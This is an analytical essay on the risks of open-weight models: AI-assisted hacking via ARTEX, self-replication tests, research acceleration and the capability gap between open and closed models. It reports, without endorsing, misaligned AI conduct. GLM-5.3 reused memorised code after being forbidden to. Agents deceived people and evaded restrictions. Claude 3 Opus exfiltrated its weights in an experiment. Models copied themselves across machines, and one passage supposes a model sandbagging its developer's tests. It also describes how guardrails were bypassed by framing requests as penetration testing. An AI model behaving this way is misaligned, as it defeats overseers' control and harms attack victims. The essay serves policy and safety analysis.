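The best evidence against open models is the FBI's analysis of ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. The attackers most often chose DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI says this is because the models are capable enough, fairly cheap, and show no visible guardrails when the user describes the work as penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system).

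DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the attackers may not have downloaded them. ARTEX connects to outside providers, and a low price matters most to someone who pays a provider for each request. An attacker who uses DeepSeek's own service has the same kind of access as a customer of a closed model. If most of the attackers did this, the service's safeguards failed, and keeping the weights private would have prevented little.

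Publishing the weights may still have mattered indirectly, because it lets any company offer the model on its own terms. The notes to Lambert's (2026) podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* link to two services that offer models with their refusals removed, including a version of a DeepSeek model. If DeepSeek had tightened restrictions on its own service, attackers could have moved to one of these.

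The choice of DeepSeek Flash also fits poorly with the case against GLM-5.3, which rests on that model's skill at building exploits. The attackers in the FBI's sample mostly preferred a cheaper model and, at least in Britain, got in through old weaknesses. A release threshold set at the ability to write browser exploits would not have stopped them. In July, a commenter on Saxe's essay was surprised by how little attackers used DeepSeek's V4 models. The change since then seems to have been in the software around the model, which supports Schneier's view that the harness matters as much as the weights. But ARTEX and GLM-5.3's weights came out within weeks of each other, so the rise since September doesn't by itself show which one caused it.

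The most detailed accounts of misuse concern Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with the ShinyHunters gang stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. The attackers used Anthropic's ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no such misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

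By the published figures, these thefts were bigger than anything in the ARTEX cases. An attacker can evidently do a great deal of damage through a closed service before the company stops it. This doesn't establish that closed models do more damage overall, because nobody can write the same report about models running on private machines.

### What investigators can see

A victim of an AI-assisted attack sees commands, sign-in attempts and internet addresses, none of which identifies the model that generated the commands. The FBI tells companies to look for signs such as the word "artex" in the label a program sends when it visits a site, but these identify only the ARTEX framework. Attackers can also change these labels, and the FBI warns that ARTEX attacks look much like those by other AI agents.

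To identify the model an attacker used, investigators need evidence from where it ran. The developer of a closed model has records of the conversations, which is how Anthropic could describe a spy group's working methods in detail. A provider that rents out an open model may have similar evidence if it keeps and reviews its records. If the attacker ran the model on their own hardware, investigators need access to that hardware.

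They sometimes get it, as the FBI's analysis shows. But careless attackers are easier to catch than careful ones, and someone who leaves an ARTEX control page open to the internet probably wouldn't set up private hardware to avoid leaving records. The FBI's sample may therefore underrepresent attackers who run downloaded weights.

How much does it mean, then, that none of these accounts traces a particular attack to GLM-5.3? Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that the model has enabled a serious attack, and let d be the chance that somebody would have publicly traced such an attack to it by now. If nobody has, the probability falls to

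p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the prior probability that someone used the model in an attack is 50%. If investigators would have traced 80% of such attacks, the absence of any report lowers that probability to about 17%. If they would have traced only 10%, it falls to about 47%. The lower detection rate seems closer to the truth for a model that people can run in private.

The delay in official reports supports the same conclusion. The FBI published its ARTEX alert about three months after the misuse began, and the NCSC reported in late November on a rise that started in September.

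The absence of evidence is much more informative about very large attacks, because people would notice that a country's hospitals had stopped working even if they didn't know which model the attacker had used. When services failed across the United States in November, the public noticed at once and suspected an attack within hours or days. A disaster on the scale that some people feared in April would almost certainly have been noticed, even if its cause remained unknown.

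### Lambert's two posts

Nathan Lambert wrote the clearest statement of the sceptical view on 6 October, then re-examined it on 30 October. In the first post he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He expected that such a leak would have clearly increased incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk.

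The first claim reasonably described the public record, but that record was already out of date. According to the FBI, attackers had been using ARTEX since August. Its developer withdrew the code two days after Lambert's post, citing abuse. Japan's regulator was receiving about 50 breach reports a day. None of this was traceable to GLM-5.3, so Lambert's narrower point about that model still held, but a reader could easily have concluded that there was little AI-assisted hacking of any kind.

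His claim about April is harder to defend. Events after August can't settle it, because a leak in April would have come before defenders had made most of their repairs.

By 30 October Lambert had seen the disclosures of Black October and a rise in reported hacks. In the second post he changed three things:

- He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he now described as a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry works with software.
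- He gave more credit to people in AI safety who had talked soberly about a new period of instability.
- He admitted that he was nervous about his position and that he isn't a security expert.

Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier post and still considered the language of Wiblin and Anthropic exaggerated. In his view, the trouble had so far been confined to those who run large digital products, and he trusts people to cope and repair what breaks. He was struck by a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it with Firefox. To Lambert, this shows how many things have to go right for an attacker, who still has to get people to visit the page. That is true, but criminals are already good at luring people to web pages.

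The new evidence was also weaker than the change in mood suggests. A surge in disclosures shows that people, many of them defenders, are finding flaws faster with AI of every kind, so it isn't evidence about open models in particular. In the podcast notes from 25 October, a security analyst reports that PHP2Shell hadn't caused a disaster yet. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but he thinks crypto companies are hacked too often to be a good indicator. The FBI's findings about DeepSeek, which are much more relevant to his question, appeared two weeks after he wrote.

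### How bad the harm has been

Whether all this counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. Here, harm is catastrophic if attacks kill thousands of people, cost more than $100 billion, or leave millions without an essential service such as electricity or hospital care for over a week. Harm is serious if it stays below that level but clearly exceeds that of earlier years, either in the number of victims or in the importance of the systems affected. Anything less counts as ordinary crime and espionage.

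No recorded incident is catastrophic by this standard, and such harm would be so visible that the lack of reports is good evidence it hasn't happened. A lower threshold would make the question harder to answer. If the threshold were $1 billion in damage from a single attack, the Binance theft might qualify, but Lambert doesn't connect it to any AI model.

Taken together, the attacks since September are serious. Britain and the United States report more attacks, Japan's figures suggest a steep rise, and the targets include governments. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. If so, this is some of the evidence about unskilled attackers that the laboratory tests of GLM-5.3 couldn't provide. However, the FBI doesn't say how many of the attackers were beginners, and some were state-backed professionals.

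Most of the individual attacks were ordinary. A theft of 67,000 people's data harms those people, but criminals were stealing far more before they had language models. The NCSC thinks basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, and that the attacks are easy to detect because the agents make so much noise. It also says the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker didn't already have. What the attacker gains is an agent that works through every possibility quickly, cheaply and without getting tired. The NCSC warns that later frameworks may be quieter, and David Chismon, who co-wrote its post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

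That judgement is about all AI-assisted hacking. Only part of it depends on published weights, and how much is unclear from the record. If attackers without open models would have switched to resold access to closed ones, the weights added little beyond a lower price. But the weights may account for much of the rise if mass attacks became worthwhile because of that lower price and the missing guardrails.

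So far Alexander's forecast fits best, at least in expecting a lot of hacking without a catastrophe, though nobody has added up the damage to see whether it reaches billions. The 5 December warning is the most likely to change that assessment, because it concerns critical infrastructure. The FBI reported campaigns against organisations in those sectors but did not report that power, water or hospital care had failed.

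## The case for drawing the line at autonomous action

The people behind the ARTEX attacks still chose the targets and started the software. While people have to do this, the number of attacks depends partly on how many people want to attack and how much time they have. A system that could carry on alone would need only computers, and if it spread to machines that nobody had located, it might be impossible to stop. Some people would therefore oppose the release of a downloadable model that can act on its own, even if they would tolerate one that helps criminals.

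### Four abilities called autonomy

"Autonomy" covers at least four abilities, and each would put the line in a different place.

| Ability | What the model can do | Possible release threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing long tasks | Complete work that takes a skilled person hours or days | It completes 40-hour tasks half the time |
| Running a whole attack | Get from a first foothold to the attacker's goal without a person choosing the steps | It succeeds against a defended network |
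| Replicating and adapting (ARA) | Copy itself, obtain money or computers, and keep running | Copies appear faster than people shut them down |
| Speeding up AI research | Help developers improve AI faster | Progress is 1.5 times as fast as without it |

A threshold based on long tasks would cover the most models, including many harmless ones, because persistence is also useful for harmless work such as repairing a company's software over a weekend. Running an attack takes hacking skill as well, and speeding up AI research takes some judgement about which experiments are worth running. A model can be a good hacker without that judgement.

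A model can also have one of these abilities without much of the others. In one experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, copied itself to another computer in a third of its attempts. But a commenter on *How far behind are open models* who uses it for programming says it needs tight supervision.

### Greenblatt's argument

Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that the line for open weights should come later than the point at which models help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had just said that it couldn't rule out such help from Opus 4. His argument has six premises:

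1. Publishing models that significantly help amateurs make these weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. The comparison is with a world where such models exist only behind good safeguards.
2. Considered alone, this makes publishing them harmful. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and Greenblatt doubts that open weights would add that much to the economy.
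3. Much more powerful AI will put far more lives at risk later. He estimates the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.
4. Open models reduce this later risk. Safety researchers outside the AI companies can retrain them and study their internals, and the public learns sooner what AI can do.
5. The reduction is probably worth more than the lives lost to biological weapons.
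6. Publishing probably becomes harmful overall once models can make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or are capable of ARA.

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that let developers get more ability from the same amount of computing. Greenblatt gives little argument for the sixth premise, but it fits with the third. A model that speeds up AI research brings the powerful systems he fears closer, and one capable of ARA could itself escape human control. He also thinks, with less certainty, that releases become more clearly harmful once models can greatly speed up research on new biological weapons.

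Greenblatt doesn't endorse publishing models that help amateurs make biological weapons, and he wouldn't campaign for it. He describes it as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He would consider such a release "a unilateral and aggressive action" by a company, at least if no impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had decided on it. He also wants developers who publish such models to filter virology out of the training data and campaign for better checks on DNA orders.

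### Checking the numbers

Greenblatt thinks these models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points gives

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

This is less than a third of his estimate of 100,000, and he doesn't show how he gets the rest. A yearly chance of 0.33% could explain it, as could a small additional chance of something much worse. For example, a 1 in 14,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills a billion people would add about 70,000 expected deaths. Greenblatt says that rare, extreme events account for much of the danger, so the second explanation is probably closer to his reasoning. He admits that the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

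His essay also doesn't calculate how far the risk of takeover would have to fall to compensate. With a world population of 8 billion,

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000125

A year of these deaths therefore equals a change of 0.00125 percentage points in the chance that everyone dies, such as a fall from 20% to 19.99875%. This makes his conclusion less strange than it first sounds, because someone who expects a large risk from takeover needs only a tiny reduction in that risk to justify the deaths.

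But an equally large increase in the risk would double the expected deaths instead of cancelling them. Greenblatt himself says this could happen if open models help people outside the AI companies make AI more capable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that publishing lowers the risk by x and a 40% chance that it raises it by x. The expected reduction is then only 0.2x, so x must be 0.00625 percentage points to break even. That is still tiny, and nobody can measure a change of either size. The argument therefore depends more on whether publishing lowers the risk than on the size of the effect.

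### Objections to paying that price

There is little evidence that open models help safety research enough to justify releasing them. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay looked for safety research using the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and found little; researchers mostly used models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If small models are enough, developers could publish those and keep the largest ones closed, at least until small models become dangerous too. Greenblatt replied that people also use a 70-billion-parameter model and will probably move to somewhat larger ones. But he also saw a substantial chance of further open models "basically not mattering", which makes the fifth premise seem much weaker.

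Companies could also give outside researchers better access to closed models, including permission to retrain them and examine their internals. Greenblatt accepts that this would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights. It wouldn't fully replace open weights, because a company could refuse access to its critics, and the wider public would learn less from a private arrangement. Still, it would allow most of the research while doing far less harm than 100,000 deaths a year.

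The people who would die haven't agreed to take this risk. Many would live in countries with no say over the release, and they might reasonably refuse to accept one kind of danger now in exchange for a speculative reduction in another. Greenblatt's citizens' assembly answers this objection in principle, but developers currently decide for themselves whether to publish weights.

Another commenter thought the most likely route from open weights to extinction was a model that deliberately did badly on its developer's tests. The developer would publish it as harmless, and it would then start to replicate. A threshold at ARA would fail to stop the release of such a model, even though this is the kind it is most important to stop. Worst-case fine-tuning might expose one, but OpenAI didn't use that method to test gpt-oss for self-replication or AI research.

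### Others who worry most about autonomy

danielms also considers self-improving AI the main danger, but concludes that governments should stop development at the leading companies and needn't ban open weights to do so. The reasoning is partly about computing. Even if an open model were good at AI research, a small laboratory couldn't afford the experiments and training needed to turn its ideas into much stronger models. danielms also thinks that the companies' unreleased models are far ahead of open ones at this research and that the gap is probably growing.

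Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was long a prominent advocate of open models. He wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He seemed to accept that some line exists, but he didn't tie it to ARA, AI research or any measurable ability.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that nobody, including the big companies, yet knows how to align AI (make it reliably do what people intend), so hobbyists with open models aren't undermining an existing solution. This weakens the case for restricting open models now, but the argument would no longer apply if the companies solved alignment.

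Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea behind an autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) threshold because they don't think rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific dangers and defend against each. They consider hacking urgent because agents can do it on their own. An agent that copied itself to a server and did little else would be a nuisance. Shutting down hospitals would be a disaster even if the agent responsible never copied itself.

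That is a good reason not to treat replication as dangerous in itself. But Kapoor and Narayanan also rely on control, meaning limits on what an agent can reach and do. They say known methods of control would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have applied those methods because it was running the agents. Once a developer publishes a model, each user has to apply them, and some won't want to.

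### How long a task open models can finish

METR measures AI agents by how long their tasks take people. It times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the time horizon isn't how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and they do worse on the messier work of real jobs.

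The published figures for open models are old. METR found in 2025 that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as leading models from late 2024. According to a commenter on *How far behind are open models*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 58 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. This put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model about nine months older.

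More recent evidence is indirect. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 roughly equal overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model released four months after GPT-5. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so GLM-5.2's should be longer if it is as good at long tasks as it is in general. A study of hacking tasks compared open and closed models more directly. Ten security professionals helped estimate how long 291 tasks would take a person, and GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, according to Clark's *Import AI 452*.

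A delay of a few months makes a considerable difference when task lengths grow quickly. If the best closed models' horizon doubles every D months and an open model trails by L months, then

open horizon ÷ closed horizon = 2^(−L/D)

By early 2026, the length of tasks that AI models could complete was doubling roughly every four months in METR's data. If an open model trailed the best closed model by the four to seven months that AISI found in hacking, it would manage tasks 30% to 50% as long. If the closed model could finish a 40-hour task half the time, the open model's horizon would be 12 to 20 hours.

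The pseudonymous louismegatron, in *louismegatron's Shortform*, argues that users can close much of this gap by running a cheap Chinese model more than once. If it succeeds at a task with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in two attempts 75% of the time. But retrying helps only on tasks the model can sometimes do. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on that last third, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to about 58%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%. The user also has to recognise the successful attempt, which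 is easy when software can check the answer but harder when the task is to plan a research project.

Task length alone makes a poor release threshold, because a strict limit would block open models for the same reason that many people want them. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, a June piece about when open agents become useful, Lambert (2026) described the model as crossing a capability threshold he had been watching carefully.

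### Whether open models can run a whole attack

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based partly on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when an approach failed. It completed three of the attacks at least once and refused none. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In the three successful attacks, GLM-5.3 used its initial access to reach internal services, made its own connections through the network and coordinated work on several machines. It also wrote software to extract the target data and repaired that software when it failed.

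Irregular had tested other open models earlier in the year. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 did best on short technical tasks. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was also strong on short tasks and was particularly effective at turning partial access into a complete attack. GLM-5.3's results follow a pattern that Irregular first saw among closed models in GPT-5.2, which was released about eight months earlier.

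Closed models remain well ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to AsiaOne, although the tests weren't identical. An unreliable model can also succeed "at least once". A model that completes an attack only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. On a live network, its failed attempts might alert the defenders before it succeeds.

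Some of GLM-5.3's success may also come from memorized code. In a different test, Irregular had the model look for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code memorized during training contributed to the answer. It sometimes provided an early clue and sometimes only supported something the model had already found. This makes the model's ability to find new flaws harder to judge, though it doesn't directly undermine the three completed attacks.

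When Irregular then forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. This matters more for an autonomous agent than for one that a person supervises at each step. A security team could tell the model to examine one server and leave the others alone, and it might not comply. Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, hidden failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. According to AsiaOne, there was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control.

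Open models can run some complete attacks by themselves in simulation. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated company attack in one of ten attempts. The ARTEX cases suggest that people also give agents most of the work in real attacks, though the FBI's findings don't show how often an attack ran from start to finish without help. There is still no good evidence that an open model could complete an attack on a well-defended network alone. Open models have therefore already passed a threshold of "any complete attack", but may not have passed one that requires a defended network.

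### Whether open models can copy themselves

*RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining resources, stealing the model's own weights, installing them on other computers, and staying there for a long time. The five leading models it tested succeeded at many of the components but posed no credible threat of replicating by themselves.

A closed model has to get past the security of the company that runs it before it can copy itself, while an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights because anyone can download them. This difference could justify a lower ARA threshold for open weights, even without considering their weaker safeguards.

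In a May 2026 test, the research organisation Palisade told AI agents to break into a server with a planted flaw, copy a model and its software there, and start the copy (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). An attempt succeeded if the copy answered questions. The open models copied themselves, while the closed models copied an open Qwen model because they can't reach their own weights.

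| Model | Weights | Successful copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 attempts, so it succeeded in only 7% overall. If a user removed its refusals, the success rate would probably be closer to 19%. The models are also improving fast. Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6% of its attempts. Air and colleagues ran these tests before Z.ai published GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability CAISI considered similar to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 might therefore break in and install a copy far more often than the Qwen models did, though it is much bigger and would need a more powerful machine.

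Some copies made further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. Longer chains are much less reliable than this demonstration suggests. In separate tests with the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. With one attempt at each stage, all three would succeed about once in 1,000 tries, though a real agent could keep trying.

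Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw, lacked the usual defences, and held a password that real web applications rarely expose. The testers also told the agents which machine to attack and made sure it had suitable graphics processors. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes a critic who compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the models reproduced on the researchers' instructions rather than by their own decision.

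Replication becomes hard to stop when copies appear faster than people remove them. Let n be the number of machines each copy attacks before someone shuts it down, and s the share of those attacks that produce a working copy. The number of copies grows if

n × s > 1

At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, each copy would need to attack just over three machines, on average, to produce another copy. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attack an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in that time.

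But those attempts would have to be on suitable machines. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the machines the agent tried had both the right processors and a flaw it could use. Then s would fall to 0.033%, and each copy would produce only 0.08 new ones on average, so the outbreak would soon end. An agent that could quickly rule out unsuitable machines would do better. Air and colleagues didn't test the search for suitable machines, which they think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

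An agent could also rent computers if it had money. A processor able to run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $720 to $1,440 a month, so each copy would have to earn, steal or receive at least that much. A person who wanted the agent to spread could pay for the first few copies. The Palisade tests didn't cover earning money or staying online while defenders tried to remove the copies, so they show replication under easy conditions but very little of the adaptation in ARA.

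AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, according to Air and colleagues. In an earlier experiment by Greenblatt and others, Claude 3 Opus took opportunities to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, but only after the researchers had trained it on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Whether a model would try to escape without being told to matters less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because it takes only one user to give the instruction.

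Open models had probably not reached Greenblatt's ARA threshold in May. They could install copies of themselves on vulnerable machines, but nobody had shown that they could sustain a growing population of copies while people tried to stop them. Stronger open models have appeared since, so the best ones can probably do more now than the May results show.

### Whether open models speed up AI research

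The best evidence about AI research comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining model performance, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

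If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is above Greenblatt's threshold of 1.5. But METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered the overall figure to 1.4, which would reduce the speed-up due to AI to about 1.3. METR also measured improvement in models' test results, which isn't quite the same as algorithmic progress. Closed models may have crossed Greenblatt's threshold, but this evidence doesn't establish that they have.

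METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that is fairly weak evidence that research will keep speeding up.

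There are reasons to doubt that extrapolation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's newer tests of public models. The models continued to improve quickly on tasks that software can check but were weaker at tasks requiring judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

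Direct evidence about open models is scarce. According to GLM-5.3's model page, Z.ai ran the model on PostTrainBench, which tests whether an agent can improve a model by training it further. But the benchmark covers one well-defined part of AI research, so it can't show how much faster a whole team would work. An indirect comparison suggests GLM-5.2 was below Greenblatt's line. GPT-5.2, which is roughly as capable, came out in December 2025, and METR thought factors other than AI help probably played a larger role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. So researchers using models at that level don't seem to have been getting most of today's speed-up.

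A METR pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives some idea of how much a better model helps. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up is for one task and is relative to an older model rather than to working unaided.

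A large gain on one task can mean a much smaller gain in research as a whole. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose half of the work is like METR's task and the other half is choosing ideas and waiting for experiments. Making the first half 1.8 times as fast would make the whole only about 1.3 times as fast. To reach Greenblatt's 1.5, AI would have to make the first half three times as fast.

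The effect of publishing such a model also depends on who downloads it. Its developer has the speed-up whether or not it publishes the model. danielms argues that a hobbyist with two graphics processors would gain little, because most ideas need expensive experiments. The largest effect would be on companies with plenty of computing power but weaker models, since they could use the published one to catch up. For open weights, a threshold of 1.5 should therefore refer to the speed-up these companies would get, which nobody has measured.

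AISI found that open models are four to seven months behind in hacking. If they are equally far behind in AI research, they would match Anthropic's October models between February and May 2027. They could take longer, because METR's evidence included unreleased models and the gap may be wider in AI research than in hacking.

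## The lead that closed models give defenders

Closed models usually reach a dangerous ability first, and open models match it some months later. In the meantime, defenders can use the closed model to prepare while its developer monitors who else is using it. This suggests a release threshold that depends on time as well as ability. Publishing a model that can break into every major browser would be reckless a week after the first such model appeared, but might be tolerable a year later, once people had fixed the flaws it exploits.

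AISI calls this interval "preparation time". Let L be the lead time, the months between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Let D be the months defenders need to make that ability much less dangerous. If D is longer than L, people stay exposed for

D − L months

A developer could hold back a model's weights until defenders have finished their repairs. If the repairs take eight months and closed models give defenders a five-month lead, the developer would wait three months. This works only if nobody else publishes a similar model first.

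The lead also depends on who has access to the closed model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to major technology, security and financial firms, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. When these organisations repair a program, everyone who installs the update benefits. But a hospital outside the scheme couldn't use the model to check its own servers for configuration mistakes, so it had no lead in fixing those.

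GLM-5.3, the first open model to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, appeared more than four months after it. Some people nevertheless think the lead is already too short to matter. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was premature in arguing in June that open models had made it pointless to debate who should have Mythos.

### How AISI measured the gap

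In July 2026, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test.

One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years of it, and 19 for someone with three to ten years. The other eight required more than ten years. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

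The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. Each model had ten runs. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so its overall result matched that of Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

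AISI's headline gap of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models. The gap was six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were cheaper on short tasks as well as on full network runs. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. An attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts with an open model, which would narrow the gap between open and closed models.

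AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long job on track. The results apply only to hacking.

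### Why the estimates differ

Later estimates of the lead range from about three to seven months. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in general ability. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

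The October and December estimates measure different things, so the gap didn't necessarily halve between those months. Barry measured hacking, where closed models had made unusually large gains in April. Raschka used general benchmark scores and compared a newer open model only with closed models available to the public. Leaving out restricted models such as Mythos 5 can make the lead look shorter than it is for the defenders who have them.

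The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers can train their models towards a public test, deliberately or by accident. CAISI found a similar pattern when comparing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% to GPT-5.5's 81.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, but 41.7% to 78.0% on a private test that involved rewriting programs in other languages.

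This may be why estimates for a single model can differ so much. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis, puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI put it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2.

The gap also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a month every month until somebody publishes a better open model. GLM-5.2 was four months behind Opus 4.6 in June, but more than six months behind by late August, just before GLM-5.3 came out. The gap that matters to defenders is the one on the day an open model is published, because their preparation time ends that day.

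| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Average since January | 4 |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
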